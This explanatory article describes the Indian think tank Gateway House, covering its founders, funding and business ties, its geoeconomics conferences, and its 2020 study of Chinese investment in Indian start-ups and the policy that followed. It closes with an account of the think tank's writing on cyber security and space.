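# Gateway House on technology and geoeconomics: its people, agenda and publications

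## What is Gateway House, and who has worked on technology there?

Gateway House, also called the Indian Council on Global Relations, is a think tank that studies foreign policy from Mumbai, India's commercial capital. Manjeet Kripalani, a business journalist, and Neelam Deo, a retired ambassador, founded it in 2009 to draw Indian companies into debate about the country's foreign policy. Its researchers write about energy, trade, the oceans, the history of Bombay and technology. When they write about technology, they mostly ask how it affects the power of states: who owns the start-ups, who supplies the networks and computing capacity, and who could cut off that supply. This interest is usually called geoeconomics, a term for both the use of trade, investment, finance and technology to gain power over other states and the study of that use.

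### Founding, money and board

The model for Gateway House came from New York, where Kripalani spent 2006-07 as a press fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American membership body that brings business people, scholars and diplomats together. She ran BusinessWeek magazine's India bureau from 1996 to 2009. Gateway House says she returned to Mumbai in July 2007 with a concept paper and approached companies with more than 40% exports, expecting them to care most about foreign policy. Deo had served as ambassador to Denmark and Ivory Coast and then as consul general in New York. They argued that Gateway House should be in Mumbai because Indian business had been doing a good deal of the country's diplomacy for a decade, while policymakers in New Delhi made little use of it.

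In Gateway House's *Founders’ message* for its tenth anniversary in 2020, the two women recalled starting out in a donor's parking lot with a small amount of individual and corporate money, and wrote that they had "decided against taking government or foreign agency funding". EducationWorld's *Gateway House think tank promoter*, a profile of Kripalani, names the Mahindra Group, a large Indian conglomerate, and the businessmen Mohandas Pai, Venu Srinivasan and Rakesh Jhunjhunwala as the early backers. Gateway House also sells memberships in four tiers, from individual to founder. The founders give no figures, so the split between members, donors and sponsors is unknown.

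Their statement about government money needs a qualification. India's foreign ministry paid for several Gateway House events, and the sums are in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Financial Assistance to the Universities/ Institutions for conducting research, seminars, conferences*, an annexure covering the five financial years to March 2021. Added up, they come to about 12 million rupees, or roughly $180,000 at the exchange rates of the time. Some 7.2 million of that went to Gateway House's geoeconomics conference and 2.7 million to a meeting of the Think20, the group of think tanks that feeds ideas to the G20. Talks with Canada took just under 1.1 million in each of two years. The list has nothing for Gateway House in 2020-21. (One entry looks odd. The 4,880,104 rupees for the conference in 2016-17 match, to the rupee, a payment to another institute for a forum with China, so one of the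 two may be a copying error.)

All of this money was for events, and the founders may have been thinking of salaries and research when they wrote their message. Still, the conference was Gateway House's most public work on geoeconomics, and the state co-hosted it and helped fund it. The founders also wrote of "eschewing foreign funding", but the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, supported the 2018 conference.

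Kripalani told EducationWorld that Gateway House is the only foreign-policy think tank in India outside Delhi, but according to the ministry's list, the ministry was also paying a China-studies centre in Chennai. In November 2025 Gateway House used a safer description, "Mumbai's first foreign policy think tank".

Gateway House's governance also has business ties. Of the eight people on its *Our Board* page, two are executives of Mahindra & Mahindra and a third, Satish Kamat, has held senior posts in the same group. Others come from Morgan Stanley's investment arm, the Tata companies and the law firm AZB & Partners, whose founding partner Bahram Vakil has also sat on a working group on foreign investment in India. K.N. Vaidyanathan, the senior fellow for geoeconomics in 2017 and 2018, was also Mahindra's chief risk officer at the time. Gateway House publishes all of this, and such ties are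 to be expected in a think tank that set out to bring business into foreign policy. But they are relevant to its work on Indian technology firms and their foreign rivals, because its patrons include large Indian companies, some of them in technology.

### What geoeconomics means there, and how the work is organised

Gateway House's conference programmes often use the word "geoeconomic" without defining it. Sometimes it means statecraft by economic means. The 2018 programme lists state-owned enterprises, private companies with digital and financial strength, multilateral institutions, think tanks and universities among China's geoeconomic tools. The organisers of the 2016 conference similarly described capital as an instrument of policy, citing currency wars and financial regulation. Elsewhere the word means something closer to commercial diplomacy, in which ministries and companies coordinate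 so that India trades and invests more abroad.

These meanings can lead to different views on technology. A commercial diplomat sees Chinese money in an Indian start-up as capital that India needs, while a strategist sees it as a possible source of Chinese leverage over India.

Gateway House lists no technology and geoeconomics programme in its site menu or staff titles. In August 2026, the menu had separate entries for "Geoeconomics" and "Space, Science and Technology" among eight subject headings, which also included energy, international security and Mumbai history. Two former fellows had "programme" in their titles, one in the International Security Studies Programme and the other in the Space and Ocean Studies Programme. The security fellow's work included cyber security. Work on technology was therefore spread across several parts of the organisation, and a single "programme" is just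 a convenient label for the output.

Gateway House mostly publishes short pieces. EducationWorld credits it with over 2,200 articles and more than 100 research papers in sixteen years. It also produces maps, infographics, podcasts and a webcast series called *Unfolding Geopolitics*, which reached its thirtieth episode in April 2026. It holds meetings too, such as a side event at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026.

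It is less clear how many people do this work. The staff page has a single research assistant under "Research Team", but Gateway House lists its fellows elsewhere. Its *Internal* list of experts has twelve entries, and EducationWorld also counts twelve scholars and fellows. One entry has "Cybersecurity and Technology" as its field, and two others mention "Digital" alongside other subjects.

### The Gateway of India Geoeconomic Dialogue

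From 2016 to 2018, Gateway House and the foreign ministry ran an annual conference in Mumbai. The first was called the Gateway of India Dialogue, and the organisers added "Geoeconomic" to the name in 2017. They described their ambition as "a Davos-meets-Manama-dialogue", after the business gathering in Switzerland and the security conference in Bahrain.

| Dates | Attendance | Technology on the programme | Named supporters besides the ministry |
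|---|---|---|---|
| 13-14 June 2016 | Over 220 delegates from 20 countries | Online finance; cyber security and terrorism | None |
| 13-14 February 2017 | 370 delegates from 22 countries | The digital economy; a defence industry for India | Exim Bank of India, Ambit, CIDCO, Signet |
| 12-13 March 2018 | Representatives of 35 countries | Law for artificial intelligence, unmanned systems and cyber crime | Exim Bank of India, Tech Mahindra, a Maharashtra state industrial corporation, Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |

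Senior speakers included S. Jaishankar, then the top civil servant in the foreign ministry, who appeared in both 2016 and 2017, and the electronics minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, who was on the 2017 programme to speak about India in the global digital economy. The results of the technology sessions are less clear. The 2018 panel was to discuss what legislation artificial intelligence and other new technologies required and how governments could enforce it. *The Gateway of India Geoeconomic Dialogue*, Huchel and Madan's report for the German foundation, records that question and the speakers' names but doesn't include an answer.

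Gateway House was a host of these conferences, but its researchers did not sit on the 2016 cyber-security panel or the 2017 and 2018 technology panels. They moderated sessions on finance, tax, China, the G20 and the oceans.

The founders called the event a "must-attend" in Gateway House's *Conference report for the Gateway of India Geoeconomic Dialogue 2018* (2018). The 2018 edition appears to have been the last, as the site menu of August 2026 lists only the three editions. In January 2019 Gateway House and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS), the German foundation, held a meeting in Mumbai under another name. The foundation's *Gateway House and KAS organize "Dialogue on Global Economic Governance"* announced it in much the same terms as the earlier conference, though as part of the G20 process.

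The ministry's support also moved to other conferences. An annexure to the Lok Sabha Committee on External Affairs' *India’s Policy Planning and Role of Think Tanks* (2023), a report by a committee of India's parliament, lists the events that the ministry organised with think tanks from April 2018. The list includes Gateway House's Track 1.5 talks with Canada and France, in which officials and outside experts meet informally, but not the Geoeconomic Dialogue. The Pune International Centre, also in Maharashtra, received 6.1 million rupees in 2019-20 for an Asia Economic Dialogue, and Carnegie India received 6 million for a Global Technology Summit. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Strategies for Strengthening India's Foreign Policy* (2024), an answer to a parliamentary question, names both events among four major conferences. These lists do not explain why the Mumbai conference stopped,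 but they show that by 2024 the ministry had other partners for conferences on economics and technology.

### The people

Akshay Mathur was director of research and geoeconomics fellow at the time of the conferences. The technology writing itself came mostly from other people.

Blaise Fernandes came from the film business. He ran Warner Brothers in India for about two decades, then worked in corporate affairs at Edelweiss, a finance company. He was Gateway House's chief executive for four years. The exact dates are uncertain, but he signed its *Conference Report for The Gateway of India Dialogue 2016* (2016) as chief executive, and only the two founders signed the 2018 report, so he had probably left the job by the middle of 2018. He remains on the board. His main job is president and chief executive of the Indian Music Industry, the trade body for recorded music, which says he writes regularly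 on intellectual property and digital governance. Record companies have money at stake in both subjects. At Gateway House he co-wrote the 2020 study of Chinese investment in Indian start-ups.

Amit Bhandari was the lead author on that study. He is an engineer and business graduate who had covered energy for the *Economic Times* and set up a research outfit inside the stockbroker CLSA India. Gateway House's *Amit Bhandari* page, which dates from December 2021, lists him as Senior Fellow for Energy, Investment and Connectivity. Gateway House still used essentially the same title in April 2026, when it billed him for a webcast on Persian Gulf oil. He specialises in oil and published a book on India and the geopolitics of oil in 2021. He seems to have come to technology by following investment into start-ups.

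Sameer Patil and Chaitanya Giri were closer to technology specialists. Patil had been an assistant director at the National Security Council Secretariat, the staff that serves India's top security body, where he handled counter-terrorism and regional security. As Gateway House's fellow in international security, he wrote about cyber attacks, drones and the arms industry. He was still writing for it in 2022, when he also published a book on cyber security. He is now in Mumbai with the Observer Research Foundation, a much larger think tank that runs the Raisina Dialogue, the government's best-known foreign-policy conference. He directs its Centre for Security, Strategy and Technology, according to the foundation's *Sameer Patil* page.

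Giri is a planetary scientist who worked on the European Space Agency's Rosetta mission to a comet. He was Gateway House's fellow for space and ocean studies, later wrote a book on India's place in space, and is now a fellow in the centre that Patil directs.

The Observer Research Foundation's *Chaitanya Giri* page dates Giri's time at Gateway House from 2012 to 2021. But Gateway House's *Chaitanya Giri* page lists nearly a decade of scientific posts before he joined, including a research fellowship from 2016 to 2018. The later start is much more plausible, and "2012" may be an error for 2018. The 2021 end date is consistent with Gateway House still calling him a fellow in May 2021 and a "former" fellow by October. While there, he also consulted in 2019-20 for the same secretariat that had employed Patil.

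Ashish Bharadwaj wrote the articles on artificial intelligence. He is a legal scholar with a doctorate from Munich and the founding dean of BITS Law School in Mumbai, and he works full-time as pro vice chancellor of World Peace University in Goa. Gateway House's *Ashish Bharadwaj* page lists him as Distinguished Fellow for Law and Education, but he also writes on technology law and patents. Between May and August 2026 he published three pieces on India's AI policy. That year he also wrote about Iranian universities and the foreign policy of middle powers.

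Individuals have set the direction of Gateway House's technology work, and the work declines when they leave. This is clearest in space, where the top entry on Gateway House's page in August 2026 was an article from 31 August 2023 about India's landing on the Moon. Cyber security may have fared better, since the list of experts still has an entry for it, but the person who built up that work now directs a centre on the same subject at another institution in the same city. Kripalani told EducationWorld that research would now concentrate "substantially on Asia", but this regional focus doesn't settle what place technology will have. The study of Chinese investment is the exception, because Bhandari and Fernandes are both still attached to Gateway House.

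## What did it find about Chinese money in Indian technology, and did policy follow?

Gateway House's most widely reported work on technology is its 2020 study of Chinese investment in Indian start-ups. Its main finding was that 18 of India's 30 unicorns, meaning privately held start-ups valued at more than $1 billion, had a Chinese investor. Less than six weeks after the full report came out, the Indian government announced that every direct investment from China would need its approval. The evidence suggests that the government was responding to a Chinese purchase of shares in an Indian mortgage lender rather than to the study.

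### From article to report

Gateway House published its first results in November 2019 in *China's strategic tech depth in India*, by Amit Bhandari, its energy specialist, and Aashna Agarwal, a researcher. They had spent a year on the work, as part of a larger project on Chinese investment in India's neighbourhood. Chinese money in Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Myanmar had mostly gone into physical infrastructure. In India, Bhandari and Agarwal found that private Chinese companies were investing small amounts in technology start-ups, which they thought was why the investment had caused no immediate alarm.

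Gateway House published a map, *India in the virtual Belt and Road* (2020), on 27 February. India had refused to join the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure building abroad, but Bhandari and Agarwal argued that China had got in anyway through start-up funding, apps and phones. They called this presence the virtual Belt and Road. They estimated the start-up money at nearly $4 billion, put Chinese brands' share of the Indian smartphone market at 72%, and credited the video app TikTok with 200 million Indian subscribers. *Chinese investments in India* (Bhandari, Fernandes and Agarwal, 2020), a full report with the same headline figures, followed on 9 March. The new co-author was Blaise Fernandes, the board member who runs the record companies' trade body.

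In November the 18 unicorns were said to "have a Chinese investor". By February they were described as "Chinese-funded", a stronger term that suggests much greater Chinese involvement.

The researchers had to build their own list of deals because the official data miss many of them. Foreign direct investment (FDI) is investment from abroad that gives the investor a lasting stake in a business. India's statistics do not count it as Chinese if it arrives through a subsidiary in another country. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, bought its stake in the payments company Paytm through a Singapore subsidiary. According to NFAPost's *India Stayed Off China's Belt and Road Initiative*, which reproduces parts of the report, the researchers "triangulated" their data from primary and limited secondary sources. This is sensible when companies disclose little, but the description is too brief for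 anyone else to reproduce the $4 billion figure.

### Checking the figures

Gateway House's count of unicorns with Chinese backing holds up best. *Chinese Venture Capital in India's Digital Economy*, by the Delhi think tank ORCA, used a different list and found a similar result, with Chinese backing for 17 of 24 unicorns. Gateway House's estimate of $4 billion in Chinese investment over five years is less certain. ORCA's paper reports that Chinese investment in Indian start-ups grew from $381 million to $4.6 billion between 2016 and 2019. If those are yearly totals, investment in 2019 alone exceeded Gateway House's five-year estimate.

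It is also unclear how many companies the researchers found. The 2019 article gives both 92 funded start-ups and "over 75" companies. These figures don't strictly conflict, but they probably come from different stages of the work. By April 2020 Gateway House was citing 95 investments, which may be a count of deals rather than companies.

Other writers repeated the numbers without checking them. *Takeover bully*, by the journalist VK Shashikumar, gives both 75 and 92. It also misreports the researchers' remark that investments were "rarely over $100 million" as an average of around $100 million. At that average, 92 companies would have received $9.2 billion, more than twice Gateway House's total of $4 billion. The actual average is about $43 million, but the investments varied widely in size. The Sunday Guardian credits Alibaba with over $550 million in Paytm and its shopping arm, and over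 $200 million each in the food-delivery company Zomato and the grocer BigBasket. It puts Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, and the fund Steadview at over $500 million in the taxi company Ola. Together, these investments make up more than a third of the $4 billion.

The 2019 article almost certainly misdescribes one percentage. Bhandari and Agarwal wrote that the investments they described made up 1.5% of official Chinese FDI in India, including FDI from Hong Kong. They also wrote that the largest Chinese deal, the Shanghai company Fosun's $1.1 billion purchase of the drug maker Gland Pharma, made up 17.7% of that FDI. This implies a total of $6.2 billion, the figure Gateway House gives in its summary of the article. But 1.5% of $6.2 billion is $93 million, less than Alibaba invested in Zomato alone. The 1.5% is more likely the Chinese share of FDI from all countries. Indian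 statistics reported by fDi Intelligence put total inflows from April 2000 to December 2019 at $457 billion, and $6.2 billion is about 1.4% of that.

In the same month as the Gateway House report, the Delhi office of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published *Following the Money* (Krishnan, 2020), which put current and planned Chinese investment in India at over $26 billion, more than six times Gateway House's figure. Krishnan's total is larger because it covers every sector, from steel and solar panels to cars, and includes money not yet spent. About $15 billion of it consisted of company plans and bids for infrastructure projects still awaiting approval, and at least another $4.4 billion had gone into new or expanded facilities. Subtracting both amounts leaves around $6.6 billion for everything else, including Gland Pharma and the start-ups, which is compatible with Gateway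 House's estimate.

| Amount | Who gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $2.34 billion | Indian government, in fDi Intelligence | Recorded FDI from China, April 2000 to December 2019 |
| $6.2 billion | Gateway House | Recorded FDI from China and Hong Kong |
| About $4 billion | Bhandari and colleagues | Estimated Chinese money in Indian start-ups, over about five years |
| At least $8 billion | Chinese commerce ministry, in Krishnan | Chinese investment in all sectors to the end of 2017 |
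| Over $26 billion | Krishnan | Current and planned investment in all sectors |

Krishnan also wrote that even these figures were probably too low because, as Gateway House noted, money arrives through third countries. For example, a $504 million investment by the phone maker Xiaomi's Singapore subsidiary would not appear in official statistics as Chinese.

### Why start-ups took the money

Bhandari and Agarwal had a plain explanation for China's success. Foreigners had funded every Indian start-up worth over $1 billion, because most Indian venture investors were rich individuals or family offices that could not commit $100 million to a company while it lost money. The losses were large. Flipkart, the online retailer that Walmart controls, lost 38.4 billion rupees in the year to March 2019, about $550 million. Paytm lost a similar amount. (The article gives 36.9 billion rupees for Paytm,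 while the newspaper headline in its own footnote has 39.6 billion, so someone probably swapped two digits.)

On the 2020 map they added that Chinese technology companies were patient because the Indian market had strategic as well as commercial value for China. Their example was Paytm, in which Alibaba bought a 40% stake in 2015. The following year, the Indian government withdrew high-value banknotes and promoted cashless payment, and Paytm, which could draw on Alibaba's experience, became dominant.

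By April, Bhandari was describing the same patience as a threat. In a webcast covered in Firstpost's *Some Indian companies with Chinese investments indulge in predatory strategies* (2020), he said that Paytm, Ola and the hotel-booking company OYO were making heavy losses with no clear route to profit, and called this predatory pricing. He worried that cautiously run competitors could not survive against them. That is a problem for the competitors, but losses alone don't show predation, which normally means pricing below cost to drive out rivals and raise prices later. Such losses weren't specific to companies with Chinese investors either, since Flipkart was losing money on the same scale under an American owner.

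### The three risks

Bhandari and Agarwal divided Chinese investors into two groups. Venture funds such as Hillhouse Capital and CDH Investments, mostly based in Hong Kong, wanted financial returns, much like Sequoia in the United States or SoftBank in Japan. Technology companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi wanted a serious presence in the Indian market. The dangers they described come almost entirely from the technology companies, but the figure of 18 unicorns includes investments by both groups.

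Bhandari and Agarwal argued that when Alibaba or Tencent leads a funding round, it advises the start-up and encourages it to adopt Chinese systems for payments, messaging or other needs, and the start-up loses control over its data. If this happens at a taxi service, a hotel site, a shop and a payment provider, someone could combine the records into an intimate profile of one person. They gave the example of Grindr, a dating app for gay men and other LGBT people. A Chinese games company bought it in 2016, and the US government ordered a sale on security grounds. They asked whether someone could use such data to blackmail an Indian official.

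The second risk was propaganda. China controls its media at home, and foreign companies that fear losing the Chinese market avoid offending its government. The paper argued that Chinese investors in Indian media and social apps could nudge coverage of disputes between India and China in China's favour. It cited reports that TikTok censored topics sensitive to Beijing.

The third, platform control, would take longest to develop. China kept foreign rivals out of its internet, which allowed Alibaba and Tencent to build closed systems that combine shops, payments and messaging. If they reproduced those systems in India, they would control access to customers. Retailers, lenders and publishers would have to follow their technical standards, and Alibaba or Tencent could decide which companies succeeded. The paper acknowledged that Google already had this kind of power.

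### Does a minority stake give that much control?

Chinese companies controlled both Grindr and TikTok, so neither case shows what a minority investor can do. The article gives no example of a Chinese shareholder extracting data from an Indian start-up or changing what it published. The count of 18 unicorns includes holdings of any size, and the authors noted that Sequoia, SoftBank and the South African company Naspers had invested in virtually every large Indian start-up. An Alibaba executive who wanted to move a company's customer data to China would have had to get past these investors.

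Paytm is the strongest case, since a 40% stake gives a lot of influence even without a majority. The 2019 article lists Paytm among companies that foreigners had "acquired outright", which contradicts the 40% stake shown on Gateway House's own map.

An investor can get access to information with a stake much smaller than 40%. In *India's Press Note 3 Gamble* (2026), Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India (not the Bhandari who wrote the study) points out that venture investors with small stakes often get board observer seats and rights to company information. This supports a weaker form of the data argument, in which the investor learns about the business and its plans without directing it. It gives much less support to the propaganda argument and very little to the argument about platform control, which would require coordinated control of many companies at once.

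Another question is whether Alibaba would act for the Chinese state. Krishnan reports that nearly 70% of China's non-state companies had Communist Party cells by the end of 2016, and that Alibaba had developed an app that tests users on Xi Jinping's thought. But Krishnan was less certain how the state used private companies abroad, and considered profit their lasting aim. On this evidence, the study made a good case for examining large stakes held by Chinese technology companies, but not for assuming that every Chinese shareholder acts for Beijing.

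### Fernandes on 5G

In *Chinese 5G*, a 2020 article for the Times of India, Fernandes extended the argument from apps to the networks they run on. He compared China's plans to a four-tier cake, with the Belt and Road at the bottom, Chinese technical standards at the top, and 5G equipment as the stand underneath. He argued that each network China sold abroad would gather more data, which would make Chinese products better and cheaper, and that China would eventually set standards for everyone. He concluded that India should buy its 5G equipment elsewhere.

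He acknowledged that non-Chinese equipment was more expensive, that Indian telecom companies were already in trouble, and that Chinese suppliers might sue them for breaking contracts, in which case the government would have to pay. He proposed subsidies, tax breaks for patents developed in India, and Indian participation in a British plan for ten democracies to fund alternative suppliers.

Fernandes's argument is weakest on data. He gives no example of a manufacturer collecting what passes through a customer's network, yet the rest of his argument depends on this happening. He also speculates that a boycott might bring poor Chinese into the streets and help to bring about democracy, which seems unlikely to result from a procurement decision. Even without these claims, India could have had good reason to avoid Chinese equipment, because a hostile neighbour could withhold spare parts and updates.

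### Press Note 3 and the app bans

On 17 April 2020 India issued Press Note 3, which required government approval for investment from any country that shares a land border with India. The rule also covered investors based elsewhere whose beneficial (ultimate) owners were in such a country. Previously only investors from Pakistan and Bangladesh had needed approval. The government said it wanted to prevent opportunistic takeovers during the pandemic.

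*Easing India's Curbs on Chinese Investment*, a brief from ISAS, a South Asia institute in Singapore, identifies the immediate trigger for the curbs as a purchase of HDFC shares by China's central bank, the People's Bank of China. Chandra Mohan (2020), in *Chinese investments in non-sensitive sectors should be incentivised*, also names this purchase as the proximate trigger. HDFC was India's largest non-bank mortgage lender, not a start-up or a technology company. The bank bought the shares while the price was low, and its stake rose only from 0.8% to 1%, according to Caitlin Sharp in *Foreign Direct Investment*, a law firm's briefing.

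Border tension is the other common explanation for the rule. *Covid-19 and FDI screening mechanisms in India*, by the Mumbai lawyers Jhunjhunwala and Narayan, calls it a retaliatory measure. But according to ISAS, the rule came a month before the border crisis, which then led the government to tighten the restrictions considerably. Retaliation therefore explains the later enforcement better than the rule's origin. The government banned more than 200 Chinese apps after Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley that June, in the deadliest clash between the two armies in decades.

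Gateway House held its webcast on 23 April, the day after the rule took effect. Its *Scrutinising Chinese FDI in India* (2020) lists the questions for the speakers, including why the rule had been necessary. Ambika Khanna, Gateway House's researcher on international law, called for a body drawn from several ministries and the National Security Council to review deals, including existing ones. The government later set up an inter-ministerial committee to consider applications. The committee only partly resembles Khanna's proposal, and any government that has to screen investments across several ministries would probably set up something similar.

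The clause on beneficial owners is the best argument that Gateway House had some influence, because it addresses the hidden routes that Gateway House had publicised. But Krishnan described the same routes in March 2020 and reported that Indian officials already thought their own figures were too low.

The study was clearly a success with journalists. Gateway House's press pages list coverage by Reuters, the Times of India, The Hindu, Mint and others. Some of the headlines, such as *China FDI constraints may put tech startups in a spot*, show that reporters used the study to explain a rule that already existed. The South China Morning Post did the same in a story about the "void" that the rule would leave for start-ups. The press pages don't list any ministry or parliamentary committee. Officials may well have read the report, or read about it, but only an official file or a minister's statement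 would show that it changed a decision.

The sequence was similar on 5G. In December 2020 a cabinet committee approved a directive requiring telecom companies to buy equipment only from "trusted sources". This was close to what Fernandes had wanted five months earlier, though by his own account the United States, Japan and Britain were already moving the same way.

### What the curbs cost, and the easing of 2026

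Press Note 3 set no threshold for Chinese ownership, so even a tiny Chinese stake could hold up a global fund. Jhunjhunwala and Narayan counted more than 150 pending applications and called the rule a major blow to start-ups. They also objected that it covered every sector, while other countries screened only sensitive ones.

Bhandari had answered this worry in the April webcast by saying that capital from Silicon Valley, Singapore and Hong Kong was still available. He was wrong about Hong Kong, at least on the lawyers' reading, which puts Hong Kong owners under the same approval requirement as mainland ones. The requirement also covered Singapore funds with Chinese investors. His own study had explained why Indian investors could not easily fill the gap.

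Recorded Chinese investment nearly stopped after the curbs. According to ISAS, the part that needed no prior approval fell from $190 million in 2019 to $0.6 million in 2024. The effect on start-ups is less clear. Konark Bhandari argues that the main problem for advanced-technology start-ups was a shortage of firms worth investing in, and that Chinese-linked funds had preferred e-commerce anyway. India's dependence on Chinese goods increased as imports kept growing, and its trade deficit with China reached $99.2 billion in the financial year 2024-25.

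In March 2026 the cabinet relaxed the rule. Investors in which owners from China or other neighbouring countries hold up to 10%, without control, can now invest without prior approval (the "automatic route"). The Indian company must report the details, according to Rediff's *DPIIT notifies changes in FDI norms for China*. The official announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves changes in guidelines on investments from countries sharing land border*, lists more money for start-ups and advanced technology among the aims. For some kinds of manufacturing, including electronic components and materials for solar cells, the government must decide on applications within 60 days. In those cases, Indian residents must keep majority ownership and control, according to the accounting network RSM.

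Companies registered in China or Hong Kong still need approval. The new rule is therefore close to the distinction Gateway House drew in 2019, as it exempts a global fund with a few Chinese backers but not a holding like Alibaba's in Paytm.

The change took legal effect on 1 May. By August, 29 investments worth 49 billion rupees (roughly half a billion dollars) had come in under it, according to The New Indian Express' *10 per cent Chinese stake rule yields result* (2026). Because of the 10% limit, very little of this money can be Chinese, and some of it might have come anyway after a wait for approval. Inflows from China and Hong Kong had already risen slightly in 2025, before the easing, according to official data in India Briefing's *China and Hong Kong FDI in India* (2026).

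In late October an official told Business Standard that the government might also reduce the paperwork for these investors (*Govt may ease FDI paperwork*, 2026). Konark Bhandari had already warned that Chinese money can pass through layers of Singapore funds that are very hard to trace, and the paperwork is one of the government's few ways to find out who is behind them.

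## How does it connect cyber security, space and alliances to national power?

Gateway House's writers on security reason much as Bhandari and Fernandes did about start-ups and 5G. They argue that when India depends on a technology, another state gains leverage because it can withhold or disrupt it, so India should build more at home and choose its partners carefully. This argument fits rockets and telecom networks well but online crime poorly. It is also hard to apply when the chosen partner is the one that might cut off the supply.

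### Comprehensive national power

Indian military writers often describe the stakes as "comprehensive national power", a term Chinese strategists developed for a state's combined military, economic, technological and diplomatic strength. *Reassessing Comprehensive National Power in the Indian Context* (Chakra Dialogues Foundation, 2026) describes it as a framework for assessing how well a state can pursue its interests, shape its surroundings and keep its influence over time. In *Cyber Power and National Security*, Nautiyal (2026) treats cyber capability as one part of comprehensive national power.

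At Gateway House, the term "national power" comes from Lieutenant General S.L. Narasimhan, its adjunct fellow for national security and China. In *China, Quad and emerging technologies* (2024), he wrote that the country that excels in new technologies will have "a decisive edge in comprehensive national power". He compared capabilities one by one, without defining the term or trying to measure national power as a whole. He counted 3,124 working satellites for the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) against 493 for China, but warned that China was catching up, with 67 launches in 2023, up from 39 in 2018. Nearly all of the Quad's satellites are American, so the total is a poor measure of India's own power.

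### Cyber security

Sameer Patil's short book, *Securing India in the Cyber Era* (2022), starts with the claim that states exploit each other's dependence on digital technology to steal data and disrupt essential services. His list of attacks outside India begins in 2007, when hackers allegedly based in Russia disabled the websites of Estonia's government, banks and news organisations. In 2010 researchers discovered Stuxnet, a virus that slowed Iran's nuclear programme and that the United States and Israel allegedly designed. In 2012 Iranian hackers reportedly erased data from 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Attackers usually route such operations through servers in several countries, which makes it hard to prove who was responsible.

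This leverage differs from Alibaba's in Paytm because an attacker doesn't have to own or supply anything. Replacing foreign suppliers would remove only some of the risk, so Patil proposes protecting critical infrastructure, training investigators and working with other governments.

Digital payments are Patil's best example of a success that created a weakness. In a 2019 paper for Gateway House, he and Sagnik Chakraborty argued that India's rapid move away from cash had brought more people into the financial system but also exposed it to more crime. The book describes how, in 2016, hackers sent instructions to move $951 million out of Bangladesh Bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and $101 million went through. Investigators linked the theft to the Lazarus group, which is based in North Korea, so crime and state power do overlap in this case.

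Cyber security and national power overlap much less on the dark web, the hidden part of the internet where anonymous sellers trade drugs and stolen data. In an excerpt on Gateway House's site, Patil calls these markets a challenge to national security and says India's main gap is in forensic skills. He wants dedicated police units and more cooperation with foreign forces. But he also cites a United Nations study of people who had bought drugs on sites that police later closed, in which only 15% said the closures had deterred them and 9% had stopped buying. His advice makes sense for policing, but the drug trade doesn't obviously give another state leverage over India.

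In *India's lead on cyber space governance* (2018), Patil turned to diplomacy, arguing that India could speak for developing countries on the rules of the internet because it shared their worries about security and growth and had a large technology industry. In 2015, India backed a model in which companies and civil society share control of ICANN, the body that manages internet addresses, while Russia and China wanted governments in charge.

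Patil went further in *Indian cyber resilience in the Indo-Pacific* (2022). He proposed that India and its partners run simulated attacks on critical infrastructure, starting with finance, and set up a Cyber Action Task Force that would include Taiwan, share intelligence and write technical standards. He modelled it on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. FATF gets much of its power from publishing lists of countries that banks then treat as risky. Patil's version has no such penalty, and Taiwan's membership would put off governments that avoid offending Beijing.

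The same article claims that India had "successfully prevented any large-scale disruptive cyberattack" like those on Estonia and Georgia. That may be true, but the absence of such an attack isn't good evidence that India's defences worked. Six months later, ISAS (2022) reported attacks on Indian power grids, hospitals, nuclear plants and banks, and concluded that India still had no coherent cyber strategy or doctrine. It recommended that India strengthen its offensive capabilities, which Patil's proposals for the region don't include.

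India's short war with Pakistan in May 2025 was a better test. In *From Missiles to Malware*, Patil (2025) described a fierce contest in cyberspace alongside the drones and missiles, with a barrage of Pakistani disinformation. In *Dissecting the Cyber Aspect of Operation Sindoor*, Sharma and Bappanad credit India's resilience mainly to strength built over years, which supports Patil's case for domestic capacity. Training has also grown. Patil counted more than 28,000 trained police and law enforcement officials in 2022, and the Press Information Bureau reported that the government's training portal had issued over 82,704 certificates by October 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one officer can earn several certificates. India's doctrine has developed more slowly, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) still found "considerable ambiguity" about it.

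### Space

Chaitanya Giri's book, *India in the Second Space Age of Interplanetary Connectivity* (2022), applies the argument to the Moon and Mars. Two superpowers competed for prestige in the first space age, but Giri expects many countries to gather around a few technological and economic powers in the second, forming what he calls astropolitical blocs. Members would share money, industry and scientists with each other and seldom with outsiders. Each bloc's leaders would build transport and communications between Earth, the Moon and Mars for members only, and would use their economic weight to change the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's principle that space is a global commons. A country outside the blocs would depend on others for access.

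Giri applied this argument to India in *India needs a new space strategy* (2021), an article for the magazine Swarajya. China and Russia had just announced a joint lunar station in response to the Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles for exploring the Moon. Giri wrote that India was "in no position to call itself non-aligned", and that staying out of the first space race had left it open to sanctions. His example was the cryogenic engine, which burns extremely cold liquid fuel and can lift heavy satellites. In the early 1990s, Russia withdrew its promise to transfer the technology under American pressure, and India did not fly its own engine successfully until 2014.

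The engine is a very good argument for domestic capacity. It is an awkward one for joining a bloc, because the country that applied the pressure now leads the coalition that Giri's article was nudging India towards. India did sign the Accords in 2023, but this has not tied it to one side. Stroikos, in *India’s Space Policy*, places the country between strategic autonomy and alignment with the United States. In 2019 Giri himself had praised India's human spaceflight programme on Gateway House's site as a joint project with Russia, which would train the crew, and France, which would contribute space medicine. (He expected a launch in 2021-22, and that date passed without a crewed flight.)

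His view of the blocs later softened. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he said in StratNews Global's *Ukraine War Could See World Divide Into Two Astropolitical Blocs* that India should avoid antagonising either side and could work with countries such as France. In Science India he also recalled that since the 1990s India had launched satellites for foreign customers and carried foreign instruments to the Moon, so working with everyone had evidently brought India more than his 2021 article acknowledged.

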